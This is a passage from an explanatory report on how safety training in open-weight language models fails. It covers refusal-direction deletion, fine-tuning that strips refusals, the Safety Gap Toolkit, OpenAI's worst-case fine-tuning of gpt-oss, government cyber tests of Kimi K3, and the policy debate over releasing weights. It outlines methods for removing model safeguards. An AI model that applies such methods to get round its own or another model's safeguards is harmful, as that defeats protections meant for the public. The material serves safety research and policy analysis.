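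The shallow-alignment account is more useful to companies that host their models than to those that publish the weights. Its most effective remedy against fine-tuning is to limit how much training can change the first few tokens of a response, and only the person running the training can apply that limit. The effect of training on recovery examples is built into the published weights, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still undid more than half of the refusals it was meant to protect.

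The low-rank account points to the most specific risk of public weights. Someone with the weights can delete a refusal direction without using harmful answers or training the model, so screening datasets or regulating fine-tuning services would not prevent it. Deletion may also leave the model more useful than fine-tuning does. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, whereas deleting the direction made little difference.

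Ordinary fine-tuning dynamics mostly matter when someone weakens safety training by accident, and better fine-tuning settings help in those cases. Under all four accounts, developers have little hope of making refusals last against a determined person who has the weights, so they can make release decisions before researchers settle which account is right.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues released the Safety Gap Toolkit in July 2025, partly because developers rarely published tests of their open models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but did not describe its methods or results. Alibaba's published tests of Qwen 2.5 apparently included no attempt to remove safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models.

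The toolkit removes a model's safeguards either by fine-tuning it on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by deleting its refusal direction. It then runs the model on 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and records how often the model complies. It measures knowledge separately, with the multiple-choice WMDP questions. It takes the option with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer, so the test can measure knowledge even when the model would otherwise refuse.

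On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama 3 family rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from typically below 5% in the original models to 95% in some of the altered ones.

With accuracy multiplied by compliance as the score for dangerous capability, the smallest and largest models would get about 0.03 and 0.04 at 5% compliance, and 0.52 and 0.81 at 95%. A developer who tested only the original models could therefore conclude that size made almost no difference to the risk. (The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, as it complied with many more requests before anyone altered it.)

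The score is a rough guide. With four options per question, a model that always complied but guessed at random would still score 0.25. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest, a wider gap than in the raw accuracies. The WMDP questions are also harmless, and answering them is very different from helping someone carry out an attack. The team also acknowledges that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at these substitutes, in which case the score would be too high.

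### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives an attacker access to what a model has already learned, but further training could also make the model more dangerous. OpenAI tested both before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including by fine-tuning.

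For the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train the larger gpt-oss model, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell close to 0%, and with mild tuning of the settings it kept its scores on general tests.

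For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and to solve specialist problems, including some they made by inserting errors into real laboratory protocols. The altered model scored slightly better than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of four internal evaluations and worse on the other three. On external tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below that level.

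For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it remained behind o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. How much it matters that refusals are easy to remove therefore depends on whether the model was refusing that kind of request.

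OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training mix roughly in half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. This is compatible with the success of stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, since a model may still learn a fact from half as many documents.

Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk of release to be small, largely because other open models already performed at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They didn't fine-tune those other models, so the real difference may have been smaller still. But a better-equipped attacker might have got further, since theirs used fairly simple tools and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

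Wallace and colleagues point out that comparing each release only with existing models also misses how small increases add up. If every new open model scores 3 points above the best one already available, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. The team therefore says that developers should consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

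### Tests of Chinese open-weight models in 2026

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested several of them, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The most detailed example is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. On 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in cybersecurity the month before. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target,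 which was the most serious outcome. The best models did so on about 20 of the tasks.

In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, so this shows a threat to weakly protected systems rather than well-run ones.

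Kimi K3's own safeguards were in place and did not stop it from trying to develop any of these attacks. For the closed US models, by contrast, the institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. More durable refusals would have made no difference here, because Kimi K3 wasn't refusing. The institutes also did not fine-tune it in the way that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, so an attacker with the weights may be able to elicit more capability from it than they did.

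*Guardrails Under Test*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports almost no guardrails on open-weight models whose refusal direction had been removed, popularly called "abliterated" models. The study was only a pilot, but its result is what we would expect from the experiments on refusal directions.

Open models also trail closed ones by less than they used to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI used a broader set of tests and put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind. If these gaps persist, a company that blocks a dangerous ability in its closed model can expect a downloadable model to have a similar ability within a year, and nobody will be able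 to enforce a block on it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

### The arguments for openness and for restraint

In July 2026 a group of technology companies argued for open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms use advanced AI without training their own, keep prices down, and give customers control of their data. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find weaknesses that a single company would miss. They add that closed models aren't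 guaranteed to be safe either, since people can steal or misuse them and outsiders can't easily see when they fail.

Research on safety training supports part of this. Studies of refusal directions, token-by-token changes and safety-critical weights need access to a model's internals, and nearly all used open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Without public weights, outsiders would know far less about why refusals fail.

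The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. That comparison works less well for misuse. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, its owner wants the repair and installs it, but an attacker who can easily remove a model's refusals will keep that model even if the developer improves the next version. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

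Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks powerful open models may carry more risk than closed ones, because safeguarding them and monitoring their use are very hard, and nobody can withdraw them. He therefore wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

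The sharpest disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does, particularly in biology, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. His argument is weaker for cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before an attack. Both sides have money at stake, since many of the signatories sell products or computing services built on open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

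The evidence on fragile refusals supports Amodei only on the point that a developer can't rely on refusals to make a dangerous open model safe. It doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous enough to withhold. Mandatory testing would settle more of this dispute if testers also tried to make the model more dangerous, as OpenAI did. Amodei's proposal covers cyber, biological and alignment risks but doesn't specify this step.

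### What governments require

US President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that calls for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models.

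The White House's AI model evaluation framework initially exempted open-weight models, even though their developers can't correct a mistake after release. In August, officials told companies they were considering including these models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether the tests involve removing a model's safeguards.

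The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do must carry out adversarial testing. The Act doesn't specify whether testers must first fine-tune away a model's refusals, and that choice could easily determine whether the model passes.

China has both encouraged open releases and stressed control. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as an unresolved tension rather than an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. A central Chinese regulation on generative AI also treats development and security as equally important. Chinese rules are well developed for AI services hosted inside the country, where the authorities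 can monitor use, but a model running on someone's own hardware is harder to supervise. Webster thinks the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and that a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might persuade it to do so.

No country can solve the problem by restricting only its own developers. Hedlin argues that the United States should instead make safer open models a national priority, because otherwise it would leave the field to China. Export controls offer limited help. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once the weights are public. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since they would endanger it too.
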